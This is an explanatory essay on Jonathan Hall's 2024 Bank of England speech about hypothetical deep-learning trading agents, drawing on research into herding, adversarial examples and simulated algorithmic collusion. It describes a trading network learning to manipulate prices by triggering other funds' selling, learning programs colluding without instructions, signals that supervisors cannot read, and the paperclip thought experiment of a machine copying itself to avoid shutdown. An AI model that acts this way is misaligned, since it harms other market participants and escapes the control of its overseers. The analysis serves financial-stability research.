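# Jonathan Hall's 2024 Bank of England warning about deep-learning trading agents

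## What Hall said, and the ideas behind it

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to choose trades, or to carry out trades that people have chosen. Early programs followed rules written by traders. Over the past decade, trading firms have added machine learning, in which a program learns its own rules from data. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter Business School on 7 May 2024, Jonathan Hall (2024) asked what would happen to financial markets if this went further and neural networks both selected trading strategies and executed them. He called such a network a deep trading agent.

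Hall is an external member of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee that identifies risks to the UK financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them. According to the Bank of England's *Jonathan Hall* page, he earned a degree in physics and philosophy at Oxford, joined Credit Suisse Financial Products in 1995, moved to Goldman Sachs in 2003 and became a partner there in 2008. He later managed a portfolio at Eisler Capital. He joined the FPC in September 2020, and his term runs to the end of 2026. He completed a PhD in the philosophy of mind in 2024. He told the audience in Exeter that his views were not necessarily those of the FPC or the Bank, and that he wanted to start a conversation.

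### Why the committee worries about amplification

The FPC was created in the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis and became a statutory committee in April 2013. Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024), in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, explain that a separate committee has this job because individual firms typically take too little account of how their actions or failure would affect everyone else. The FPC can give the UK's financial regulators binding directions on a few matters, such as bank leverage and mortgage limits. It can also make recommendations on many other matters, and it publishes warnings.

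Hall described a stable system as one that absorbs outside shocks and an unstable system as one that amplifies them, which is why he called "the forces of amplification" the FPC's enemy. His example was the autumn of 2022, when the Bank had to step into the market for gilts (UK government bonds).

Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, describe how that episode unfolded. Many pension schemes had invested in funds that bought gilts partly with borrowed money. After the government's fiscal statement of 23 September, gilt prices fell very fast. The yield on 30-year gilts, which rises as the price falls, went up by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days, three times more than any earlier move over a similar period. Lenders asked the funds for more collateral. The pension schemes could not send cash quickly enough, so the funds sold gilts, which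 pushed prices down further and led to more selling. The Bank stopped this cycle by buying £19.3 billion of gilts between 28 September and 14 October.

The funds in the gilt episode were trying to stay solvent, and the damage came from many of them doing the same thing at once. Hall warned that neural networks could produce more of this. He also warned that a trader could make a shock worse because it profits from doing so, which was not part of the gilt episode.

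### Networks, training and reward

A neural network turns one set of numbers into another by passing them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the answer to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is useful. In a trading network, the inputs might be recent prices and company accounts, and the output might be an order to buy. People usually call a network "deep" when it has more than three layers. Hall gave the example of GPT-3, a language model with 96 layers and 175 billion adjustable numbers. Nobody can predict what such a network will do by reading its weights. Hall pointed out that people likewise predict a colleague's behaviour by knowing how she reacts to things, not by interpreting her nerve cells. He was therefore interested in a network's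 reaction function, which is how it responds to each situation, whatever its designers intended.

How the network gets its weights matters a great deal to Hall's argument. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, illustrates the two main methods with trading examples. In supervised learning, developers give the program past cases with the right answers, such as the recent trend in a share price and the price one second later. The program adjusts its weights until its predictions are close to those answers. A person still writes the rule that turns a prediction into a trade ("if the price is about to rise, buy").

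A reinforcement learning program learns by trying actions in a simulator or a real market, without correct answers to copy. Actions that earned more become more likely in similar situations. The AFM gives the example of a market maker, a firm that continually quotes prices at which it will buy and sell. The firm's program places a buy order at the fifth-best price level because doing so contributed most to profitable runs in the past. The programmer supplies the list of possible actions but does not know in advance which one the program will take.

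Training maximises a measure called the reward function. For a trading agent, the obvious choice is profit, perhaps with penalties for risk. A firm could also refine the reward function by having a person repeatedly choose between two outputs, the method behind much of the success of chatbots. The drawback, Hall noted, is that nobody wrote the resulting reward function or knows exactly what it is.

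Hall distinguished two ways these trading agents could go wrong. In model failure, the network does not do what its makers asked. The standard example is an image classifier that labelled a picture of a panda a gibbon, with great confidence, after researchers made changes to the picture too small for a person to see. In model misspecification, the makers give the network the wrong goal and it follows that goal exactly. Hall illustrated this with the old thought experiment of a super-intelligent machine that is told to maximise a paperclip factory's output and ends up devoting the whole universe to paperclips.

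More and harder training should make a network misread prices less often, but it can also make a network that pursues profit at the market's expense better at doing so. The second problem is built into trading, because each trader seeks returns while the public interest is in a stable and efficient market. Hall returned to the point at a later event where, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, he called financial markets an obvious testing ground for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

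### Markets as information processors

Hall argued that how trades get made matters to people other than traders because a market is an information-processing system. Traders digest news about the world, and their trades produce prices that businesses and households use to make decisions. The idea is old in economics. In a passage from a 1945 essay, quoted in Eli Dourado's *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek described the price system as a "mechanism for communicating information". In his example, if someone finds a valuable new use for tin, its price rises, and people everywhere use less of it without knowing why.

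Hall defined a fair price as one that appropriately reflects all available information. Eugene Fama defined an efficient market in similar terms in 1970. Cochrane (2013), in *Eugene Fama*, explains that when a signal suggests an asset will be worth more in future, competing traders try to buy it and bid the price up until it reflects the news. They do this for profit and don't need to care whether the price is right.

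Real markets only approximate this, and Hall gave two reasons. Traders miss some information or give it too little weight. Constraints such as loss limits and narrow mandates also force them to buy or sell regardless of price. Each imperfection supports its own style of trading.

Value traders look for gaps between market price and fair value. If a bond worth 100 trades at 95, a value trader buys it, which helps push the price back up. Flow-analysis traders try to predict what other people are about to do. If a large fund will have to sell a lot more of that bond tomorrow, a flow-analysis trader sells today at 95, hoping to buy back at 92, and this pushes the price further below fair value. Hall admitted that real trading mixes the two, and that most human traders spend much of their effort modelling each other.

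He then imagined a neural network for each style and, "at the risk of anthropomorphism", named them Val and Flo. Val is a deep value-trading network trained on all the price history and fundamental data it can read. Flo is a deep flow-analysis network trained in an environment full of other traders who respond to its actions.

### The claims to be judged

Hall called his analysis "an extended thought experiment". It contains five claims, and he did not have equally good grounds for them.

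- **Deep trading agents are possible.** Hall saw no reason why a network could not, one day, replicate the analysis of a brilliant human trader. He pointed to no working example.
- **They would make markets more alike and more brittle.** If the best networks resemble each other and drive out human traders, many positions could fail together. Hall called this an intuition about the medium term, said it was not guaranteed, and thought that new AI models might well increase diversity at first.
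- **They could learn to collude without instructions to do so.** This claim had the most direct support, a simulation study by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which trading programs reached profits close to those of a cartel.
- **They could learn to amplify shocks.** If Flo does best in unstable markets, it has a reason to make them more unstable. Hall put this "at the extreme" of what might happen and cited no experiment that showed it.
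- **Training, rules and tests could reduce the risks.** He proposed practice in simulated markets with several agents, tight loss limits and a kill switch, training on the regulatory rule book, and stress tests designed to reveal how an agent reacts. On rule training he saw "room for cautious optimism".

Hall said he was not claiming that the risks would arise. They came from possible future uses of deep trading agents, not from "anything I am seeing in the market today". Trading firms were cautious because an unpredictable network endangers its owner first. As he understood it, some firms used deep learning to find trading signals and then put those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. He also noted that market instability can cause financial instability but is not the same thing, so a network that disrupted a market would not necessarily produce the sort of crisis that the FPC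 exists to prevent.

Hall gave no dates or probabilities, which makes his warning hard to refute. He described what deep trading agents would do if they existed, so their absence in 2024 is not evidence against his claim. The separate steps in his argument are easier to check. For example, researchers can test whether networks trained in similar ways make similar trades, or whether learning programs collude when the market is noisy.

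### What trading firms were using

For his account of current practice, Hall relied on a study by the AFM, the Dutch regulator, based on fieldwork from 2022. According to the AFM's own summary, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, the firms it studied, which trade with their own money, used machine learning in 80% to 100% of their algorithms for liquid instruments such as shares and futures. But they tended to prefer linear and logistic regression, which are standard statistical methods, to neural networks. The models could have thousands of inputs, nearly all of them variations on recent prices and the state of the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. They did not use economic fundamentals. Whatever a model predicted, the program could take only a few hard-coded actions, such as sending or cancelling an order.

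The AFM found that none of the firms used reinforcement learning, though most thought it might become a promising technique. The regulator was blunter than Hall about the risk. It thought a trading program using reinforcement learning would probably learn to manipulate the market.

This supports Hall's statement that he was describing a possible future, but the evidence is limited. The study covered four firms that held positions for extremely short periods, and the AFM warned that they did not represent even high-frequency trading in general. A network like Val, which uses fundamental data and might hold a large position for months, would more likely be found at a hedge fund or an asset manager, and the study covered neither.

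A later and wider survey, the AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), collected answers from 323 firms in the first half of 2025. Among those that used machine learning, 36 (80%) used supervised learning and 13 (29%) used reinforcement learning. The "none" of 2022 is therefore out of date for the Dutch industry. But the AFM did not report how many of the 13 used reinforcement learning to choose trades, so the figure does not show that deep trading agents were in use. Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, according to Les Commons's MNI report *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

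### How the speech went down

David Milliken's Reuters report (2024) went out the same day and led with the most dramatic of the five claims, that firms must avoid AI strategies that seek to profit from stoking instability. Milliken noted that Hall's views were personal and the concerns "largely hypothetical for now", but he left out some of Hall's caution. Hall had argued that deep trading agents were theoretically possible, whereas Milliken wrote that it was "viable" for investment firms to develop them.

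The trade press focused on what its readers could be held responsible for. A day later, Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep* stressed that heads of trading would answer for whatever their algorithms did, and quoted Hall's line that "the buck stops with the manager". It also quoted Oliver Blower, chief executive of the financial technology firm VoxSmart and a former bank trader, who accepted that there were risks but said that investment banks should not ignore AI because it could help to solve old pricing problems in the bond market. His reply barely conflicted with Hall's warning, since he was talking about pulling together a bank's scattered information for its trading desks, not about letting a network choose and execute its own strategies.

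Lawyers read the speech for what clients should do now. Ashurst's *Finance Regulatory Update* presented it as a scenario and found mostly themes that regulators had raised before: who signs off an AI system, who oversees it, and who monitors its output. Taylor Wessing's *AI matters* (2024) said the views were Hall's own but offered useful pointers to how regulators were approaching the subject. Shorter notices kept his "could" but dropped his other hedges. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2024) reproduced his three areas for future work almost word for word but omitted his remark that he saw none of this in the market. Emma Radmore's *BoE looks at AI and financial stability* also left out the thought experiment.

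The headline of Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* said that AI trading bots "will pose risks", though the article kept Hall's "could" and called Flo hypothetical. The article placed the speech in Bristol instead of Exeter and put "severe financial disturbances" in quotation marks, although the phrase does not appear in the published speech. It also said Hall worried that people might be unable to intervene in a crisis because AI-driven trading would be too fast and complex. Hall does not make that argument in the published speech, and he asks for human oversight with a kill switch.

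## How value-trading networks could make markets brittle and alike

In his first warning, Hall imagines a value-trading network called Val that does its job well, takes over from human traders, and then fails, possibly at the same time as many similar networks. This could happen even if Val pursues the right goal.

### From forecaster to crowded trade

In Hall's account, developers first train Val on every past price change and all the readable data about economic fundamentals, until it works as a simulation of the market. To turn this forecaster into a trader, they add Val's own risk, profits and losses, along with limits that force it out of losing positions. They may then adjust its reward function with human feedback.

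Suppose markets stay calm for a long time after that. Val handles more data than people can and adjusts prices faster, so it earns more. Investors move their money to it, and human traders in the same business lose their funding and leave. Hall had seen this happen in trading on economic news. Early in his career, he prepared several possible trades before the US employment figures came out, then rushed to execute the right one. By 2024, he said, no sensible person thought they could reliably make money that way.

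Speed decides who wins at news trading, though, and the winner is obvious almost at once. A value trade may take months or years to pay off, so investors would need much longer to learn that Val was better. Hall also accepted that people working with technology would stay competitive in some areas.

Up to this point the public gains, because prices move closer to fair value. But as more money goes into a strategy, each trade earns less, and Hall expected traders to borrow more to keep up their returns. Suppose a trade that used to earn 5% now earns 1%. To keep earning 5%, ignoring interest, a fund must hold positions worth five times its investors' money. If prices then fall by 4%, the investors lose 20% instead of 4%.

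### The panda and the gibbon

Hall thought that Val might also behave erratically, and his evidence was the panda that an image classifier took for a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph that a network called GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added this pattern to it:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

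Here x is the image (a long list of numbers), y is the correct label, θ is the network's weights, and J is the error that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising each number in the image would increase or decrease the error. The researchers kept only the direction of each effect and moved every number by the same tiny amount, ε, in whichever direction increased the error. They set ε to 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looked the same to people, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

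Such small changes matter because they add up across many inputs. If a unit in the network adds up n weighted inputs and the average weight has size m, the pattern can shift the total by εmn. With 100,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, changes of 0.007 shift the total by 7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that they often have essentially no effect.

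Hall asked whether bad luck or a deliberate attack could let a tiny move in market prices flip Val's signal from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. The experiment gives little support to the bad-luck version, because everyday price movements aren't computed from Val's weights. An attack is more plausible. The attacker might not need the weights, because networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered image. But unlike someone altering an image file, the attacker would have to pay for trades that moved many prices in a precise pattern while other people were trading.

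In other respects, such an error is worse in a market. Anyone can see that the panda is still a panda, but Hall pointed out that a person would struggle to tell whether a sudden sell signal was a mistake or reflected something real in the pattern of prices. Mislabelling a photograph also leaves it unchanged, but if Val wrongly sells a large holding, the price falls and other networks take in the lower price as data.

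Developers can reduce the problem by training a network on altered examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with handwritten digits and cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so a manager could not rely on low confidence as a warning.

### Efficiency, reserves and 1998

Hall expected a market full of networks like Val to be efficient, but he used ecology to argue that efficiency is not enough. The systems ecologist Robert Ulanowicz proposed a measure of a system's health that depends on both its efficiency and its resilience, or ability to absorb shocks. Resilience needs reserves or redundancy, such as a second food source an animal can eat if the first one fails. According to Hall, natural ecosystems cluster in a "window of viability" where efficiency and resilience are balanced.

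It isn't clear that this carries over to markets. Hall himself asked whether AI might allow more efficiency without any loss of resilience. He doubted it because networks were brittle and crowded strategies needed more borrowing, but neither reason depends on ecology. He also didn't calculate Ulanowicz's measure for any market or estimate where a market's window would lie, so the comparison is an illustration, not evidence. The idea of reserves does carry over fairly directly, since a market's reserves include investors with spare cash and different opinions, who will buy when others have to sell. If all the capital has gone to one strategy, few such investors are left.

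Hall's main precedent, which did not involve neural networks, was Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders. In the mid-1990s, other funds and banks were hiring mathematicians to profit from the same kind of quantitative trading. The general idea was to double up when a trade lost money. The Asian crisis of 1997 and the Russian crisis of 1998 ended the boom, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue of LTCM. Hall noted that the fund's risk calculations did not go back far enough to include volatile periods such as 1987.

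A network could make a similar mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, Brunnermeier (2026) imagines a trading system trained on data from decades of falling interest rates. Holding long-term bonds was profitable throughout that period, so the system may simply learn to hold them. When rates start to rise, it keeps holding them and loses money.

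Flash crashes are closer to Hall's subject because trading programs drove them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes how algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value in the crash of 2010. Hall worried that the same self-reinforcing selling might spread from high-frequency firms to programs with much larger positions.

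### How similarity removes the safety in numbers

A short calculation shows how much similarity matters. Suppose N traders hold equal positions, the return on each position has standard deviation s, and every pair of returns has correlation r. The variance of the average return is:

s²[1/N + r(1 − 1/N)]

With 100 unrelated positions (r = 0), the standard deviation of the average is 0.10s, because most gains and losses cancel out. With r = 0.5 it is about 0.71s, so the hundred positions spread risk about as well as two independent ones. Adding more traders barely reduces the standard deviation, because as N grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the second approaches r. With 10,000 traders, it is still about 0.71s.

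Ross and colleagues used the same formula to study language models as traders. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios, removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between price and fair value, and measured how strongly the rest was correlated between models. Pairs of more capable models agreed more, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging more models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model, which corresponds to an r of about 0.5. The link with capability is less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs, because all 21 pairs were drawn from the same seven models.

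They also simulated a market in a single asset. When the models had accurate information about fair value, prices tracked it better as models replaced random traders. When every model also read false commentary that the fair-value figure was 25–30% too high, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Because the models were alike, the market's accuracy depended heavily on whether their shared view was right. This fits Hall's picture of good years followed by a sudden failure, although these were language models reading text, whereas Val would learn from prices and accounts.

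### Shared models or shared risk rules?

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) tested more directly whether similar models cause market-wide selling. Kohli simulated AI agents that manage ordinary investors' savings in 20 large US stocks. Each agent relies on one of a few AI providers for its views and makes modest adjustments around a fixed long-term mix. Half the agents sell when markets become volatile, and 30% halve a client's holdings after a 15% loss. The agents' orders move prices. Kohli drew the underlying returns from 8,312 days of real data and based the providers' market shares on chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. Kohli took the figure for agreement between models from Ross and colleagues.

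With these settings, the agents' views were about as varied as those of two independent investors, much like the r = 0.5 case above. Yet making the models more alike did not deepen the market's worst falls. Shared views mostly led agents to sell one share and buy another, which concentrated trading in particular shares but had little effect on the whole market. The market fell when automatic risk rules made many agents cut their shareholdings at the same time. When agents managed 5% of the market, their trading pushed the index down by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

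Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 39.7% fall of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points and the 25.3% fall of 1998 by 2.5 points. They did not deepen the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

The remedies that worked were the ones that changed the agents' trading rules:

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the worst agent-driven falls |
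|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping the agents' trading when it gets heavy | 35% smaller |
| Giving agents different risk-rule settings | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

This suggests that Hall emphasized the wrong cause. He mainly argued that firms would converge on one best network, and he mentioned similar stop-loss rules only as a further cause of herding, but in Kohli's model the rules cause most of the damage.

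But the model leaves out important parts of Hall's argument. Its agents cannot borrow, so crowded strategies never become leveraged. They also have little room to act on a shared belief that the whole market is overpriced. When Kohli gave every agent a falsely pessimistic reading of the news for five days, the index did fall, by about 1.2%. Having many providers does help when only one provider's model goes wrong. When the error reached only that provider's agents, the index fell 1.05% if the provider served 80% of all agents and 0.19% if it was one of ten equal-sized providers.

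Evidence from real markets is scarcer. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) reports that herding by algorithms increased capital outflows from emerging markets after US monetary shocks, but only in periods of stress. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reports a simulation of similarly trained agents in which the correlation between their positions stayed roughly stable under stress while the risk of joint losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3%, so a supervisor who watched only correlations could miss the increase in risk.

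### When people cannot interpret the market

Brunnermeier gives a different reason why markets could become fragile. In a scenario he calls asymmetric understanding, AI agents predict people's behaviour well, but people cannot interpret or reliably predict theirs. Normally, a human trader who thinks a price has fallen too far will buy, which helps limit the fall. If networks she can't interpret are moving the price, she can't tell whether the fall is a mistake, and it may go further before it reverses, so she stays out.

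This could happen even if the networks all differed. Brunnermeier expects AI strategies to vary and to be unreadable even to other AIs, so if he is right, diversity alone would not make Hall's market safe. He calls his policy ideas speculative, offers no simulation or data for this mechanism, and thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks. His remedy, which is close to Hall's point about reserves, is to keep a separate, slower venue where people could still trade if AI trading broke down, and to accept some loss of efficiency in normal times.

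### Could the networks stay different?

Hall acknowledged that networks might stay varied if they had different training data, settings and profit horizons, because they would then respond differently to the same shock. He doubted this would last. Human traders differ partly because each can absorb only a little of the available information, but once firms agreed on the best network design and could process all the readable data, nobody would have a financial reason to fund an alternative.

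Some experiments support the more hopeful view. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Investors using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, coordinated closely but were prone to runs. According to the ECB's version of the article, each default during training lowered the value these investors placed on staying invested. Language-model investors were less prone to runs and more varied, but harder to predict.

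Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a herding experiment that earlier researchers had run on finance professionals. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, while the professionals did so 46–51% of the time. Information cascades, in which participants copy others and disregard their own information, appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

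This is reassuring about copying, but it doesn't contradict Ross and colleagues. Two models can reach the same conclusion from the same news even if neither responds to the other, which is closer to what Hall feared.

In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the economist Raghuram Rajan asked whether correlated behaviour was the greatest danger. He pointed to the portfolio insurance of 1987, when investors used formulas that required selling as prices fell. But he also cited the work by Anand and colleagues as a sign that varied designs weaken coordination, and asked whether AI might keep trading when people panic.

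### What Hall asked of managers

Hall did not think better training could fully solve these problems. Retraining a network on new data helps it adapt but can overwrite what it learned before. Explaining a network through a simpler approximation also has limits, because one explanation can fit several subtly different networks. He wanted managers to watch constantly for erratic output, set stop-loss limits and keep a kill switch. A manager who chose a complex network over a simple model would be responsible for any harm the difference caused.

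Kohli's results suggest a problem with the stop-loss limits. A limit protects one firm by making it sell into a falling market, but if many firms have similar limits, they sell together. Kohli's simulations suggest keeping such rules but changing how they operate. When losses triggered the selling, spreading it over five days made the worst falls 34% smaller. When volatility triggered it, varying the settings between agents made the worst falls 65% smaller. However, a firm that sells slowly while its rivals sell quickly may get a worse price, so managers acting alone have little reason to slow their selling first.

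Brunnermeier calls the kill switch partly an illusion. Shutting down a trading network abruptly can leave its hedges unfinished and set off demands for collateral. Programs also supply most of the market's liquidity, so switching off many of them would remove buyers just when sellers needed them. A manager can still sensibly switch off one faulty network while the rest of the market works normally, but the objection applies when similar networks fail together and every manager uses the switch. Checks on individual firms have the same limitation. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows in theory that a market can be extremely fragile even if every agent passes its own audit.

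Hall thought it less dangerous for deep learning to find the signals and simpler programs to trade on them, which he understood some firms already did. Simple models can be brittle too. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten 3s and 7s, by much more than they had altered the panda, a basic logistic regression's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. But people can more easily work out what a simple program will do and restrict its actions. Even so, several firms' networks could find the same signal, and their simple programs could all trade on it at once.

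## How flow-analysis networks could learn to collude or worsen a shock

A sudden sell-off hurts a value-trading network like Val, but Flo, which trades on predictions of what others will do, could profit from it. Hall feared that networks like Flo would learn to stop competing with each other, or even to make shocks larger. Simulations support his fear about collusion fairly well. His claim about shocks goes further and has less evidence, though research from 2026 comes close to what he described.

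### From predicting orders to causing them

Hall noted that high-frequency programs already do simple versions of Flo's job. They analyze the order book or send small orders to see how others respond. Some sell to a large institution that is buying, then quickly switch to buying alongside it.

Suppose developers train Flo by reinforcement learning in a simulated market where the other traders are also learning programs. A certain fund sells whenever the price has fallen by 2%, and Flo learns to profit by selling just beforehand. Later it tries selling when the price has fallen by only 1.5%. Its sale takes the fall to 2%, the fund sells, and Flo buys back at a lower price. Because that action earned more, training makes it more likely, whether Flo predicted the fund's sale or caused it.

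A more capable network would not correct this by itself, as the paperclip story shows. The machine in that story copies itself before the factory owner tries to switch it off, because stopping would reduce paperclip production. Flo's goal is profit, and its reward function counts the money it made by triggering the fund's sale like any other profit.

### Why collusion needs no agreement

Hall's argument about collusion comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two traders choose whether to hold back or trade aggressively. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both are aggressive, each earns 1. If only one is aggressive, that trader earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, a trader earns more by being aggressive, whatever the other does.

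Now suppose the game continues indefinitely, and each trader holds back until the other is aggressive, then trades aggressively for ever. Let δ be the weight a trader puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's. Holding back for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the next round counts at least half as much as this one, neither trader gains by cheating, and they never need to speak to each other. Economists call this weight on the next round, δ, the discount factor. Hall's footnote says cooperation is better "unless the discount factor is very high", which reverses the term's usual meaning. He evidently meant that traders must not discount the future too heavily.

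Hall also wrote that if all players understand this, they will all cooperate, which overstates the result. If each trader expects the other to be aggressive in every round, neither gains by holding back, so permanent competition is stable too. The calculation shows that collusion could last once it existed, but not that learning programs would ever start colluding.

### A simulated market with learning speculators

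Hall relied on a 2024 version of a study that tested this. The July 2025 version, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), simulates a market in which a new contract trades in each round and expires at the end of it, like an option on its last day. A few speculators know exactly what the contract will pay. A noise trader buys or sells at random. Another group of investors ignores the news and buys when the price is below the contract's long-run average value. The market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, but can't tell them apart. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the risk of mispricing the contract.

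The researchers then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for every trade size in every situation. The situation consists of the last round's price and contract value, plus the current contract's value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the discount factor (δ in the previous calculation). The program mostly tries random trades at first, then increasingly picks the trade with the highest Q. It cannot send messages and has no information about who its rivals are.

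A simplified version with no noise and a fixed price response shows how much the programs could gain by colluding. Suppose a contract is worth 12 more than its average, two speculators know this, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8, and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. If they collude, each buys 3 units, the price rises by 6, and each earns 3 × 6 = 18. A speculator who cheats by buying 4.5 units earns 20.25 and leaves the other with 13.5. Putting these profits into the repeated-game formula gives a minimum δ of 0.53.

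Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale from competition to cartel:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit)/(cartel profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profits score 0 and perfect-cartel profits score 1. In the example, a profit of 17.5 would score 0.75. The near-cartel profits that Hall cited score near 1. However, according to Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the programs colluded when there was little random trading and when there was a lot, but not at levels in between.

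### Punishment and over-caution

When noise is low, the programs learn what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously as long as the last price moved only moderately in response to the news. If it moved a lot, which suggests that somebody traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while, and profits fall.

Dou and colleagues explain how programs without strategic foresight learn to collude. Early on, rivals trade at random, so aggressive trading earns a lot and gets a high Q. As random trading fades, every program becomes aggressive and profits shrink. Through occasional experiments, the programs then find that caution earns more after a moderate price move. Cautious trading produces further moderate moves, so the pattern sustains itself. After a large move, aggression still has the highest Q, so the programs trade aggressively, which serves as the punishment.

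For this to work, speculators must be able to tell from prices whether somebody cheated, and heavy random trading hides the cheating. Investors who ignore the news must also make up a large part of the market. Without them, the market maker concentrates on inferring the news from orders, so even competing speculators trade cautiously to avoid giving it away, and prices show too little about who did what.

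When noise is high, the programs collude because of a learning error. Suppose that aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8, that α is 0.1, and, for simplicity, that the program ignores future profits. One unlucky loss of 40 cuts the Q of aggressive trading from 10 to 5. The program then switches to cautious trading and, once it has almost stopped experimenting, may never correct that estimate. A lucky profit of 60 would instead raise the Q to 15, but the program would keep trading aggressively and later results would bring the estimate back down. Underestimates of aggressive trading therefore last longer than overestimates. If this makes all the programs too cautious, they all earn more.

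Price-trigger collusion is a natural result of maximising profit in a repeated game, but over-caution is not, although Hall described both that way. The researchers found that a higher discount factor strengthened price-trigger collusion and made little difference to over-caution. The distinction matters for forecasts because a better learning program might overcome its over-caution by discovering that it could gain from trading more aggressively, whereas a price-trigger strategy would still punish it for doing so.

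Either way, Dou and colleagues found that more collusion meant lower liquidity, larger pricing errors and less informative prices. They measure informativeness by dividing the variance of the speculators' total orders by the variance of the random orders. In the example with two speculators, collusion cuts their total purchases from 8 to 6, which lowers this measure by 44%.

Hall also warned about opponent shaping, in which one learning program acts partly to influence what another learns. Flo might make aggressive trading costly for a rival until the rival learned to trade more cautiously. Hall said such interactions could shift the reward function itself, but in the research he cited, the rewards stay fixed and the opponent's behaviour changes. He also worried that programs would develop signals that people could not interpret, perhaps hidden in patterns of order sizes. Supervisors would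 struggle to monitor such signals, but programs can collude without them, as the simulated speculators did using only past prices and values.

### Would it happen with real traders?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues avoid this problem by defining collusion as behaviour in which traders earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They accept that over-caution might not count as collusion under the stricter definitions used in earlier research. Brown's objection matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but it doesn't affect the price that other investors pay.

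A more damaging objection is that profits attract competitors. In the example, if a third informed trader arrives while the first two are buying 3 units each, the newcomer's best choice is also to buy 3. All three then earn 9, the same as under open competition. The first two could try to include the newcomer in the arrangement, but collusion is harder to sustain in larger groups. The minimum δ rises from 0.53 with two traders to 0.75 with ten. In the simulations, too, collusion weakens as the number of speculators grows. Hall's warning is therefore most plausible in markets where only a few firms have the necessary data and technology.

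The learning programs are also much simpler than a deep trading agent, and they need many rounds in a market whose basic features never change. Dou and colleagues reply that collusion survived across many learning settings, and that Q-learning underlies many more advanced methods. Goldstein adds that results from AI experiments should carry over to real markets, because being in a laboratory does not affect a program's behavior as it can a human volunteer's. This answers only part of the objection, because even a program that behaves identically in identical conditions would face new rivals, changing rules and news unlike anything in its training.

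Every speculator in the simulations used Q-learning, and firms with different systems might not develop the same behavior. If Hall is right that firms will converge on one best design, this objection will weaken over time.

In 2024, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing programs built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level in a simulated market for goods. But in the mutual-fund experiment described earlier, language-model investors coordinated less closely than Q-learning investors. Neither experiment involved speculators competing to trade on private news, so it is uncertain whether language-model traders would collude in the market that Dou and colleagues built.

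### Making a shock larger on purpose

Colluding speculators earn more by trading less, which makes prices worse but does not enlarge a shock. Hall also claimed that Flo might amplify shocks for profit. He thought this tendency could stay hidden on normal days and appear suddenly when a shock hit.

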